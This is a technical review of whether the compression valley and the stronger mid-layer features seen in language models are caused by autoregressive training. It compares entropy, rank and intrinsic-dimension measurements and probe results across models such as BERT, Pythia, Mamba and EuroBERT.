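# Whether mid-depth compression and strong mid-layer features come from autoregressive training

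## Two mid-layer effects and how they are measured

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) reported that the middle layers of many language models compress a text into a few directions, and that these layers often give better features for other tasks than the last layer does. After comparing language models with image models, they attributed both effects to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) or image patch from the ones before it.

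The compression valley and the mid-layer advantage appear in the same layers, but they are measured differently. The compression valley is a fall in the spread of a text's token vectors in the middle layers, followed by a recovery, and a researcher can compute it without choosing a task. The mid-layer advantage is the best intermediate layer's test score minus the last layer's, so its size depends on the tests. A model can show either effect without the other. For example, Skean and colleagues found that BERT, an early Google language model trained to fill in hidden words, gave better features from an intermediate layer than from its last one, although its layers compressed the text very little. An explanation of the valley may therefore not explain the advantage.

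### Layers, masks and training objectives

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, through which a position collects information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total at a position is its residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule for Llama, Meta's family of open language models, as

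$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

The rows of $H_i$ are the token vectors in the stream just before block $i$, $F_i$ is the block's computation, and RMSNorm rescales every row to the same length. RMSNorm rescales only the copy that goes into the block, so the vectors in the stream keep their raw lengths, and whatever an early block adds stays there until a later block cancels it. Researchers usually use "the representation at layer 12" to mean the stream at that point.

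Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask, so position 5 can draw on positions 1 to 5 but not on later ones. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, and the softmax function then turns those scores into weights of zero. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, so if every text opens with the same start token, the vector at that position is identical for all texts at every layer.

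Training objectives differ in what the model has to predict and in which positions count towards its error, or loss.

| Objective | Example | Where the loss falls | Usual attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | From "the cat sat on the", predict "mat" | Every position | Earlier positions only |
| Masked | From "the cat … on the mat", restore "sat" | Hidden positions | Both directions |
| Joint-embedding | Give two crops of one photograph similar vectors | The vectors of the paired inputs | Both directions |
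| Masked diffusion | Restore a sentence with one word hidden, then another with nearly every word hidden | Hidden positions, at many masking rates | Usually both directions |
| Supervised | Given a photograph, predict the label "cat" that a person attached to it | The label | Both directions |

Contrastive training is joint-embedding training that also pushes the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart. A masked diffusion language model differs from BERT mainly in the range of masking rates. Its training includes texts with almost every token hidden, so it can write a new text by starting with only hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. The image comparison by Skean and colleagues covered every row of the table except masked diffusion. It used ViT as the supervised model, BEiT and MAE as masked models, DINOv2 for joint-embedding training, and AIM for autoregressive training on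 patches.

"Autoregressive" itself covers several design choices that usually arrive together. The training loss makes them visible:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

The causal mask limits each prediction to the preceding tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$. The target $x_i$ is the next token, so by the top layer the vector at "the" has to represent "mat". The sum runs over all positions, so a text of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand predictions, compared with roughly 150 for BERT, which was trained with about 15% of the tokens hidden.

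Engineers can vary these choices separately. The LLM2Vec method takes a trained Llama 3, removes the causal attention mask and trains the model further. Mamba, a state-space model, keeps the next-token target and the loss at every position but has no attention, and so no attention mask. Its recurrence, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, still prevents each position from using later tokens. A comparison of BERT with Pythia, a family of autoregressive research models, varies the mask, the target and the density of the loss together.

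### Measuring the spread of a text's vectors

Put the token vectors of one text into a matrix $Z$, one row per token. The Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ give the total squared size of the set along each of its principal directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum yields shares that add up to one. Matrix-based entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

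$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Skean and colleagues define a family of entropies and mostly use this one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same quantity using the singular values of the token matrix, whose squares are the eigenvalues.

For four tokens, entropy is highest when four directions carry a quarter each, which gives $H = \ln 4 = 1.39$ nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.17 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use, which is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The maximum entropy rises with the length of the text, to 6.9 nats for a thousand tokens if the vectors have at least a thousand coordinates, so a fair comparison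 requires texts of equal length or dividing each entropy by its maximum.

An entropy of 0.17 nats can arise in different ways. The four vectors may have turned to point in almost the same direction, losing most of their differences. Or they may still be at right angles, three with length 1 and the fourth with length 9.8. The fourth vector's squared length is then about 97, and the shares are again 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. In that case the three ordinary tokens are as distinct as before, and without the long one their entropy is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three. The rescaling before each block would even restore all four to equal length, giving the block an input with an entropy of 1.39 nats. The distinction matters because real models contain such long token vectors. They result from massive activations, which are hidden values, usually on the first token, that exceed the others by orders of magnitude.

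The formula also doesn't subtract the mean of the vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that adding the same vector to every token preserves the variance of the tokens around their mean. But if that shared vector is large, it becomes the top direction of the uncentred matrix and lowers the entropy, even though the tokens still differ from each other as much as before.

Skean and colleagues apply the formula to two sets of vectors. Prompt entropy is computed from the token vectors within one text, and the compression valley is a dip in this quantity. Dataset entropy is computed from one vector per text, the average of its token vectors, and measures how widely a collection of texts spreads out. Neither quantity determines the other. If the tokens of each text collapse onto a single direction, but that direction differs for every text, prompt entropy is zero and dataset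 entropy is high. If every text has widely spread tokens with the same average, prompt entropy is high and dataset entropy is zero.

*Layer by Layer* states a theorem that dataset entropy grows faster when prompt entropy is maximal than when it is minimal, but the proof omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues. With that division included, both cases reduce to $N$ vectors of equal length in random directions, and dataset entropy is close to $\ln N$ in both as long as $N$ is much smaller than the number of coordinates.

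Papers on this topic also use several measures besides entropy. One is anisotropy, the largest share $p_1$, which is 0.25 in the even example and 0.97 in the lopsided one. It does not measure how the remainder is distributed. With $p_1$ = 0.5, the other half may lie along one other direction (an entropy of 0.69 nats) or be spread evenly over a hundred (3.0 nats).

Effective rank counts directions, so it equals $k$ if $k$ directions carry equal weight and the rest almost none. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the exponential of an entropy over the shares of the singular values, whereas matrix-based entropy uses the shares of their squares. For the lopsided example, effective rank is 2.2, while matrix-based entropy gives 1.2, because squaring increases the share of the largest values. Effective rank is an upper bound on the exponential of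 matrix-based entropy, not a lower bound as Skean and colleagues state, so a large effective rank does not guarantee high entropy. It does not guarantee useful features either, since many directions may carry variation irrelevant to the task.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. Batra and colleagues estimate it with TwoNN, which compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. The two distances are nearly equal in a high-dimensional cloud, but along a line the second is often much larger. Intrinsic dimension can be low where effective rank is high, as with a thread wound through a room, which has an intrinsic dimension of one but extends in three directions. It can also move in the opposite direction to entropy, because a single token with a very large norm dominates the eigenvalues but is only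 one of hundreds of points in an estimate built from local distances.

Skean and colleagues found strong correlations between their measures and task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is weak evidence that the measures predict a layer's usefulness, because almost any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will correlate across a couple of dozen neighbouring layers in one model. Batra and colleagues ran a harder test, using one measure at a time to choose the layer in 383 combinations of BERT-style encoder, dataset and evaluation settings. Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 percentage points over the last layer. Choosing by effective rank gained 0.45 points, while choosing by entropy lost 0.29 and choosing by intrinsic dimension lost 0.90. These models did not have a deep valley, so the result may not carry over to Llama or Pythia, but it does show that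 feature quality cannot be read directly from an entropy curve.

### Measuring the quality of features

Researchers usually measure a layer's features with a linear probe. They freeze the model, record the layer's vectors for a set of labelled examples, train a linear classifier on them and score it on examples it has not seen. They repeat this at each layer. If the score falls towards the top, the label has become harder to extract with a linear rule, but the information may still be there in another form. Batra and colleagues therefore also trained a small nonlinear network, with 256 hidden units, on every layer.

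A probe needs one vector per text, but a layer produces one per token, so a rule called the readout reduces them to one. The readout can be the mean of the token vectors, the last token's vector, or the vector of a special classification token like BERT's. For tasks about two sentences, Batra and colleagues use a fourth rule that combines the means of both. Under a causal mask, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and the mean mixes it with the vectors of early tokens, which reflect only a few words each. The last token is also an awkward choice because, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out, an autoregressive model learns to predict the next token there and never learns to summarise a sentence. Batra and colleagues found that the readout can shift the best layer a long way, with the best layer tending to be early for means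 and late for classification tokens.

Much of the evidence for the mid-layer advantage in text comes from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests vector representations of texts. Skean and colleagues used 32 of its English tasks. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent. Nine involve grading the similarity of two sentences, six involve clustering, four involve reranking candidate texts, and three involve deciding whether two texts match. Only the classification tasks involve training a classifier on the vectors. The other 22 rely on distances or angles between the raw vectors, so a large component common to all texts lowers scores by making every pair look alike. A linear probe can cancel such a component with its constant term. Two layers that hold the same information may therefore score the same with a linear probe but very differently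 on MTEB.

The name "mid-layer advantage" can also mislead, because the measure is positive whenever any intermediate layer beats the last, even if that layer is not near the middle. In sentence-similarity experiments on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the last layer always scored below the best layer, but that the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. If a study records only the gap to the last layer, readers cannot distinguish this pattern from a broad peak at half depth.

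### What else differs between released models

Most of the evidence on both effects comes from models that different groups built for different purposes. Skean and colleagues' main language comparison was between BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M. BERT-base and Pythia-410M differ in size and training data as well as objective. BERT-base has about a quarter of Pythia-410M's parameters and half its layers. It was trained on books and Wikipedia, while Pythia was trained on a far larger mixture that includes web pages, scientific papers and code.

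Normalisation may matter more than any of these. Llama and Pythia use pre-norm, which normalises the input to each block but leaves the residual stream alone. BERT normalises the stream itself after every addition, which keeps its token vectors at roughly similar lengths. No token vector in BERT's stream can therefore be a thousand times longer than the others, whatever the training objective. If the valley in Llama comes from such a vector, BERT's lack of a valley is no evidence about masked training. Sun and colleagues identify pre-norm as the choice that makes massive activations and attention sinks occur together. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of the attention of many heads regardless of its content.

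Models also differ in whether they begin every text with a start token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues list such conventions among the limits of their analysis, which covers only decoders, the transformers with a causal mask. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) ties the growth of these outsized values to weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's weights towards zero, and favours the explanation that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, produces them. Two autoregressive models with identical architectures could therefore differ in these values solely because their training recipes differ.

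A single training label can also cover different kinds of models. Batra and colleagues include both encoders and encoder-decoders in their group of contrastive sentence models, although the two share little beyond a late stage of training. They call their training labels "descriptive strata rather than causal explanations", and the same caution applies to any survey of released models, including the one that produced the autoregressive claim.

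### What each candidate cause predicts

If the training objective causes both effects, changing it while holding architecture, data and size fixed should create or remove them. Skean and colleagues propose that strict left-to-right prediction drives a model to discard non-local detail as depth increases, then expand again what the prediction needs. A masked or supervised model with strong compression at mid-depth, or with clearly better features there, would be evidence that autoregression is not necessary, but autoregression could still be one of several causes.

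The causal-mask explanation groups the models differently. If the mask causes compression, any model with it should compress, whatever its training target, and a masked diffusion model with attention in both directions should not, even though it also generates text. Mamba, which has no attention, should have a valley if compression comes from the lack of access to later tokens, but not if it comes from masked attention itself. The mask should also make averaged readouts of features worse, because early positions have so little text to draw on. But this applies at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why the last layer in particular does badly.

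Depth could produce compression before any training takes place. A known theorem, restated in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, shows that repeated self-attention without residual connections or feed-forward blocks pulls all tokens towards a single direction extremely fast. Real transformers have both components, but *Transforming Rank* (2026) still finds that effective rank collapses with depth in untrained pre-norm networks of every width tested, and that only a normalisation that subtracts the mean from each block's output prevents it. If depth were the main cause, the valley should deepen as layers are added, under every objective, and some of it should be present at initialisation. Depth alone does not predict the recovery, which requires something that makes the late layers spread the tokens out again.

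The dominant-token hypothesis makes the narrowest predictions. Leaving that token out of the calculation, or keeping it at a normal size, should remove the valley, and models without such a token should have no valley, whether or not they are autoregressive. The hypothesis predicts little about features. When the token is the same in every text, it adds nearly the same vector to every average, which a linear probe can compensate for. On MTEB tasks that compare raw vectors, the token should lower the middle layers' scores, so any peak there would occur despite it.

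Distance from the training task is an explanation only for the strong mid-layer features. On this account, late layers specialize in the training task, so the last layer does badly on any test that differs from it. The mid-layer advantage should then appear under every training objective, and its size should depend on the test. For a supervised image model, it should be small on the labels the model learned and larger on unfamiliar material. An autoregressive model should still need its full depth to predict text. This matches the finding by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer in models where linear probes worked best on the middle layers. The explanation neither requires nor rules out a compression valley, and the two effects could occur in the same layers by coincidence.

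## Compression across depth in released language models

For text, the evidence linking the compression valley to autoregressive training comes from a comparison of three small models. Skean and colleagues fed passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia's featured articles, to Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT-base, and measured the token vectors at every layer. They left out section headings and passages of fewer than 30 tokens. They plotted the results against percentage depth because the models have different numbers of layers.

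### Pythia, Mamba and BERT on the same text

Prompt entropy stayed high at every depth in BERT but dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers. Skean and colleagues describe Mamba's curve as flatter, with less spread than BERT and less compression than Pythia's middle layers.

The dip in Pythia is easy to reproduce. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a dip in six decoders from five families (Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom), using about 7,500 school mathematics problems instead of Wikipedia. In Pythia-410M the dip came at layer 5 whatever the input.

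Entropy ignores the order of the tokens, so Skean and colleagues also measured curvature, which depends on it. If $z_k$ is the vector of token $k$ in a passage of $L$ tokens, the step to the next token is $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$, and curvature is the average angle between successive steps:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

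Curvature is zero when the token vectors advance along a straight line. For unrelated vectors of equal length it is about 120 degrees, because each step away from a point partly undoes the step that led there. Curvature is a useful check on entropy because a very long first-token vector affects only one of the $L-2$ angles between successive steps. Skean and colleagues report that the token path in Pythia-410M's middle layers became smoother during training, so the vectors of ordinary tokens there must have changed too, not only the length of the first.

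They also tested how much typing errors change each layer's vectors. They corrupted every passage twice, with split words, random character changes and neighbouring-key typos, and checked whether the two corrupted versions still had similar vectors. One of their scores, LiDAR, compares the scatter of vectors among versions of the same passage with the scatter between passages. Comparisons between models are rough because each model splits misspelt words with its own tokenizer, so the same error can disturb more tokens in one model than in another.

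The paper is inconsistent about Mamba. In the caption of the three-model figure, Skean and colleagues group Mamba with Pythia as models whose middle layers change markedly, and call only BERT stable. In the caption of another figure, which shows only Pythia and Mamba, they call Mamba the more stable of the two, which agrees with their main text. These statements could all be true if Mamba changes more than BERT and less than Pythia, but then its curve is not really flat.

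Later measurements support a difference between Mamba and transformers without settling how flat Mamba's profile is across depth. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that state-space models keep a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers, and that the first principal component explains more of the variance in transformers. Mamba's rank could still vary with depth, however. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that, on two collections of long documents, the rank of the last layer was 36% and 39% of the highest rank at any depth for Mamba-1.4B, and 29% and 32% for Mamba-2.8B. The rank of these models is therefore not flat across depth, and it ends far below its peak instead of recovering from a valley as Pythia's does.

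How compressed Mamba appears also depends on which of its vectors a researcher measures. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), Mamba's recurrent state, the memory it carries from token to token, pointed in nearly the same direction after each of ten sentences on unrelated topics, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The model's token outputs, averaged over each sentence, varied clearly between the sentences. Mamba would look like the most compressed model of all if compression were measured on its recurrent state.

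Mamba is an important comparison because it is autoregressive but does not use attention. Mamba-370M and Pythia-410M are close in size, and both learned next-token prediction on the Pile, a large open collection of text. If Mamba has no deep valley, next-token training is not enough to produce one. Pre-norm would not be enough either, since Mamba also normalises the input to each block and adds the output to a residual stream. Something else in Pythia would have to contribute, and attention is the obvious candidate. Skean and colleagues come close to this position in their conclusion, which describes a bottleneck in "autoregressive transformers", but their introduction attributes the valley to autoregressive models in general.

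### The argument from seeing every token

Skean and colleagues attribute the gap between BERT and Pythia to BERT's ability to use all the tokens at once. They argue that BERT therefore doesn't need to discard non-local details as Pythia does.

The comparison does not test this explanation, because BERT and Pythia also differ in normalisation, depth, size, training text and the share of positions that contribute to the loss. Any of these differences could produce the same two curves. Low entropy also does not mean that a model has discarded anything, since one very long token vector is enough to produce it.

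Mamba is a better test of the explanation, and the result counts against it. Like Pythia, Mamba has no access to later tokens. It also has to store everything it keeps about a passage in a fixed-size state, whereas Pythia can access each earlier token directly. If restricted access forced a model to discard information, Mamba should compress at least as strongly as Pythia, but Skean and colleagues report that it compresses less.

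The same reasoning could predict the opposite result, that BERT has the lower entropy. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so all positions can draw on the same set of tokens, and averaging over the same set makes their vectors more alike. Under a causal mask, each position averages over a different set.

Two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 with bidirectional attention provide a more direct test. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy was higher than in the original Llama 3 after unsupervised training alone, but lower after an added supervised stage. Both versions can attend to every token, so this access alone does not determine the entropy. Both also received further training, so the results do not isolate the effect of removing the causal mask.

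Skean and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the tokens in each passage with tokens from the same passage. Entropy in Pythia-410M's middle layers fell sharply, and they conclude that the model detects the repetition and discards redundant information. But repeated tokens make a text's input vectors less varied in any model. Without the same test on BERT, the result could reflect either autoregressive training or something common to all language models.

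### Encoders and decoders

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) found the same division in a wider survey before *Layer by Layer* appeared. It measured anisotropy at every layer in three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and in decoders that included GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. Anisotropy rose to a peak in the middle layers of the decoders and then fell, but it stayed roughly level across the layers of the encoders. The paper also tracked Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B through pretraining and found that anisotropy grew and then stabilised, so training must contribute to the pattern.

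The bell-shaped anisotropy curve looks like the entropy valley turned upside down, and both measures are calculated from singular values. But Razzhigaev and colleagues computed anisotropy on batches of at least 4,096 vectors from a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia, after subtracting the mean, while Skean and colleagues computed entropy on one passage at a time without subtracting it.

The difference narrows down the possible causes of the bell. Suppose every token vector is the sum of the same shared vector of length 10 and an individual variation of length 1. Without centring, the shared vector accounts for 99% of the total squared length. Centring removes it completely. Suppose instead that one vector in 500 has length 100 and the others have length 1 and no common direction. The long vector accounts for about 95% of the total, and centring barely changes that figure, because the mean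 contains only a five-hundredth of the long vector. The decoders' bell therefore cannot come from an offset common to all tokens, but it can come from a few very long vectors, as the first-token explanation holds, or from a real loss of variety among the ordinary ones.

The survey adds less evidence than its number of models suggests, because many of them share a design. RoBERTa and ALBERT are close descendants of BERT, and all three use bidirectional attention, train on a masked objective and normalise the residual stream after every addition. Nearly all the decoders combine pre-norm with a causal mask and next-token prediction. Adding Falcon to GPT-J and Llama 2 makes it less likely that the bell shape is an accident of one training run, but does not show which of their shared features produces it. Separating the effect of normalisation from that of the objective would require a masked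 encoder built like a modern decoder.

### An encoder that narrows in the middle

EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, is such a model. Its blocks are modelled on Llama's, including pre-norm, but it uses attention in both directions and masked training with half the tokens hidden. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, compared EuroBERT-210M with two decoders, Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M, and found nearly the reverse of the earlier pattern. The encoder's representations narrowed strongly in the middle layers, while the decoders' representations widened there and contracted at the end.

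The table gives their results for the latest group of checkpoints at the first, middle and last layers. Intrinsic dimension is the TwoNN estimate, and the right-hand column shows the number of principal components that together explain 70% of the variance.

| Model | Effective rank (first / middle / last) | Intrinsic dimension (first / middle / last) | Components for 70% of variance (first / middle / last) |
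|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-210M | 197 / 7 / 119 | 68 / 34 / 45 | 93 / 1 / 34 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 / 204 / 2 | 45 / 68 / 12 | 96 / over 100 / 1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 88 / 214 / 2 | 44 / 64 / 15 | 53 / over 100 / 1 |

Skean and colleagues also used Pythia-410M on WikiText and found that its middle layers were the most compressed. Since the model is the same, the conflicting Pythia results must come from the measurements, which differ in several ways.

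The most important difference is where in the block the vectors come from. Skean and colleagues measured the residual stream, while Bernas and colleagues recorded the activations of the feed-forward part of each block. Skean and colleagues also measured several points inside Pythia's blocks and found that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts often showed only mild compression. Marked compression appeared after these outputs were added to the residual stream. High rank in the feed-forward activations at mid-depth is therefore compatible with marked compression in the residual stream at the same depth.

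The very large values that an early block leaves in the stream may also explain the contraction at the end. The middle blocks do not produce such values, but a late block that cancels one has to produce an equally large value of the opposite sign, which could dominate that block's activations. Bernas and colleagues attribute the contraction to prediction instead, but their measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

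The samples also differ, because Bernas and colleagues pooled tokens from many texts into one matrix. Their figures therefore mix variation within texts with variation between them. They then approximated that matrix as a product $ZH$, where the rows of $H$ are a limited set of "concept" directions and $Z$ holds non-negative weights, and computed all the measures in this reduced space. Their effective rank is also less sensitive than prompt entropy to a single dominant direction, but this difference is too small to explain the reversal, since a direction that is dominant enough would lower both measures.

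The encoder results may well depend on the model, since BERT and EuroBERT differ in normalisation, masking rate, data and age. The middle layer of EuroBERT had an effective rank of 164 in the earliest group of checkpoints and about 3 by 130,000 to 180,000 training steps, so the collapse developed under masked training with bidirectional attention. If the residual stream also collapses, autoregressive training is not necessary for mid-depth compression. The published figures do not establish that it does, because a block's output can lie almost entirely along a single direction and still be too small to change the spread of the residual stream it is added to. Computing the prompt entropy of EuroBERT's residual stream would settle this without new training.

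Bernas and colleagues propose a theory of anisotropy that does not depend on autoregression. They argue that the vectors of frequent words move little during training, so the model samples a small, nearly flat region around each of them. In their account, gradient updates then mostly strengthen the few directions along which activations already vary, making these directions more dominant. To test this, they compared the size of the gradient along the main directions of early activations with its size along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, the gradient energy per direction was about 21 times as large along the main directions as along the others early in training, and 2.3 times as large late in training. Decoders showed a similar and usually stronger concentration.

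The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some anisotropy under either objective, but it does not explain the results in the table. Bernas and colleagues found that word frequency has a weaker effect in EuroBERT than in Pythia and SmolLM2, and they suggest EuroBERT's high masking rate and balanced mix of languages as reasons. Yet EuroBERT has by far the strongest collapse in the middle layer.

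### Rising dimension and falling entropy

The widening that Bernas and colleagues saw in decoders agrees with an earlier result on intrinsic dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five autoregressive models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most, and it peaked in the intermediate layers of every model. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

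To obtain these figures, Cheng and colleagues took 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, and kept only the last token's vector from each. Each estimate used 10,000 of these vectors. Their estimator, GRIDE, compares the distance from a point to its $2k$-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its $k$-th. Varying $k$ let them look for a range in which the estimate was stable, since the estimate reflects noise when neighbourhoods are very small and the curvature of the whole point cloud when they are very large.

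The peak depends on meaningful text and on training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the dimension stayed low at all depths. In Pythia, the dimension grew and the peak sharpened during training. Classifiers for sentence structure, meaning, sentiment and toxicity reached or approached their best accuracy at layers within the peak, while information about sentence length declined.

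*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the peak with longer texts (100-word passages from WikiText) and a different estimator (TwoNN), though still for last-token vectors. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen also had another peak near the output.

A peak in intrinsic dimension can coincide with a valley in entropy because the two are measured on different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy uses all the tokens of one text, including the first. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension using one token from each of thousands of texts, and never the first. The tokens within a passage could lie mostly along a few directions while the last tokens of different passages varied in many ways.

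Intrinsic dimension and entropy can move in opposite directions even on the same set of points. For example, 10,000 points along a thread that winds evenly through a room, with the origin at its centre, have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Their entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, because they spread equally along three directions. If the points instead fill a solid rod ten units long and one unit wide and deep, neighbouring points are only about a tenth of a unit apart, so the rod is locally three-dimensional and the intrinsic dimension rises to 3. But the squared spread along the rod's three axes is in the ratio 100 : 1 : 1, so the shares are 98%, 1% and 1%, and the entropy falls to 0.11 nats, even though no single point is unusually far out.

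Low entropy in Pythia's middle layers therefore does not prove that the representations there are simple. The ordinary tokens may vary in more ways than in earlier layers, but by amounts too small to affect the eigenvalues much. Skean and colleagues call the dip in entropy an "information bottleneck", which assumes a loss of information that entropy does not measure.

Intrinsic dimension is just as sensitive to the choice of sample. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimated it for pools of tokens in models including Pythia-2.8B, and found that its average over layers rose early in training and later declined. Cheng and colleagues reported that it grew until the end of training in Pythia-6.9B. The two studies differ in both model size and the vectors sampled, and the results do not show which difference explains the disagreement.

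Cheng and colleagues did not include a masked model, so their results cannot show that autoregressive training causes the peak they found. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and the prediction error. This correlation was calculated from only 15 points, which are not independent because they come from five models each tested on the same three collections of text.

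### The limits of comparing released models

The four models that matter most to the argument differ in several respects at once:

| Model | Training target | Access to later tokens | Normalisation | Reported pattern at mid-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Hidden tokens | Yes | Stream, after each addition | High entropy in the stream |
| EuroBERT-210M | Hidden tokens | Yes | Input to each block | Collapse in feed-forward activations |
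| Pythia-410M | Next token | No | Input to each block | Low entropy in the stream, high rank in feed-forward activations |
| Mamba-370M | Next token | No | Input to each block | Flatter entropy than Pythia |

Pythia and Mamba, the closest pair, have the same training objective but differ in how information passes between tokens. Every pair that differs in objective, such as BERT and Pythia, also differs in access to later tokens, so comparisons among these four models cannot separate the effects of the two. A larger survey would have the same problem, since decoders nearly always combine a causal mask with next-token prediction, and encoders usually combine bidirectional attention with masked training.

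A single counterexample can still refute a general claim, but it cannot show how much the training objective contributes in Pythia. Measuring that requires changing the objective while keeping the architecture, data and rest of the training recipe fixed.

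## Which layer gives the best text features in released language models

The mid-layer advantage appears in many more models than the compression valley does. Skean and colleagues used the 32 MTEB tasks to score every layer of two decoders (Pythia and Llama 3), the state-space model Mamba, the masked encoder BERT and the LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ran from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near half depth. Skean and colleagues call the pattern "architecture-agnostic" because both transformers and state-space models showed it.

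BERT and Mamba both give better features before the last layer, although BERT was never trained to predict the next token and neither model has Pythia's deep entropy dip. The advantage of an earlier layer therefore requires neither autoregressive training nor a deep dip. Autoregressive training could still enlarge the advantage or move the best layer towards the middle, so the size of the advantage and the position of the best layer both matter.

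### The size of the gain

An earlier and smaller study by the same group gives the averages for three models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, used 32 MTEB tasks and compared the last layer with the best one:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 |

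These gains are all near the bottom of the later 2% to 16% range, so 16% looks extreme rather than typical. An earlier layer beat the last layer on 96.6% of tasks for Pythia and on every task for the other two.

Mamba gained the most, although the same study found that a larger Mamba's entropy stayed fairly stable across depth while Pythia's fell in the middle layers. If compression produced the better features, Pythia should have gained more. This is mild evidence against compression as the cause, since the difference is only half a point and the models differ in size.

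Some of the gain also comes from how the comparison is made. The best layer is chosen from all the layers, including the last, so its score can never be lower than the last layer's. With two dozen layers and some noise in each score, the best score will usually be higher than the last layer's even if all the layers are equally good. Chance inflates the averages, but it alone is unlikely to explain why the last layer does worse on nearly every task in several models.

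Comparisons with brain activity give a similar result. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that compare the layers of language models with brain recordings, and it reports that many decoders match the recordings best in their intermediate layers. In four encoder-decoder models, which read a text with one stack of layers and write with another, the last layer was never the best match either.

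Studies agree less on where the peak falls than on whether there is one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also measured MTEB scores layer by layer, and found that they rose from the early to the middle layers, fell over an intermediate stretch and recovered near the top. The pattern held for classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity in all the models tested. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not reliably from the very last. These results agree with Skean and colleagues that the last layer is a poor default, but conflict with theirs on the middle layers, where scores dipped.

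### How the readout moves the best layer

Batra and colleagues ran the widest survey of which layer is best, covering 13 datasets and 25 models with 66 million to 581 million parameters. The tasks are classifying single texts, judging pairs of texts, rating sentence similarity and answering multiple-choice questions. For each workable combination of model, dataset, readout and probe, they trained a probe on every layer, averaged the scores over three random seeds and recorded which layer scored highest.

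Of the resulting 617 curves, 30% peaked in the first third of the model, 23% in the middle third and 48% in the last third. For classification, 42.2% peaked in the first third, only 9.8% in the middle third and 48.1% in the last third.

Much of the split comes from the readout. With the mean of the token vectors, 61.1% of the curves peaked in the first third, whereas with the classification token, 66.8% peaked in the last third. These figures are not directly comparable, because Batra and colleagues used the mean only for classification and the classification token for every kind of task. But the effect remains within classification, where 23% of the curves that used the classification token or the last token peaked in the first third and 67% peaked in the last third.

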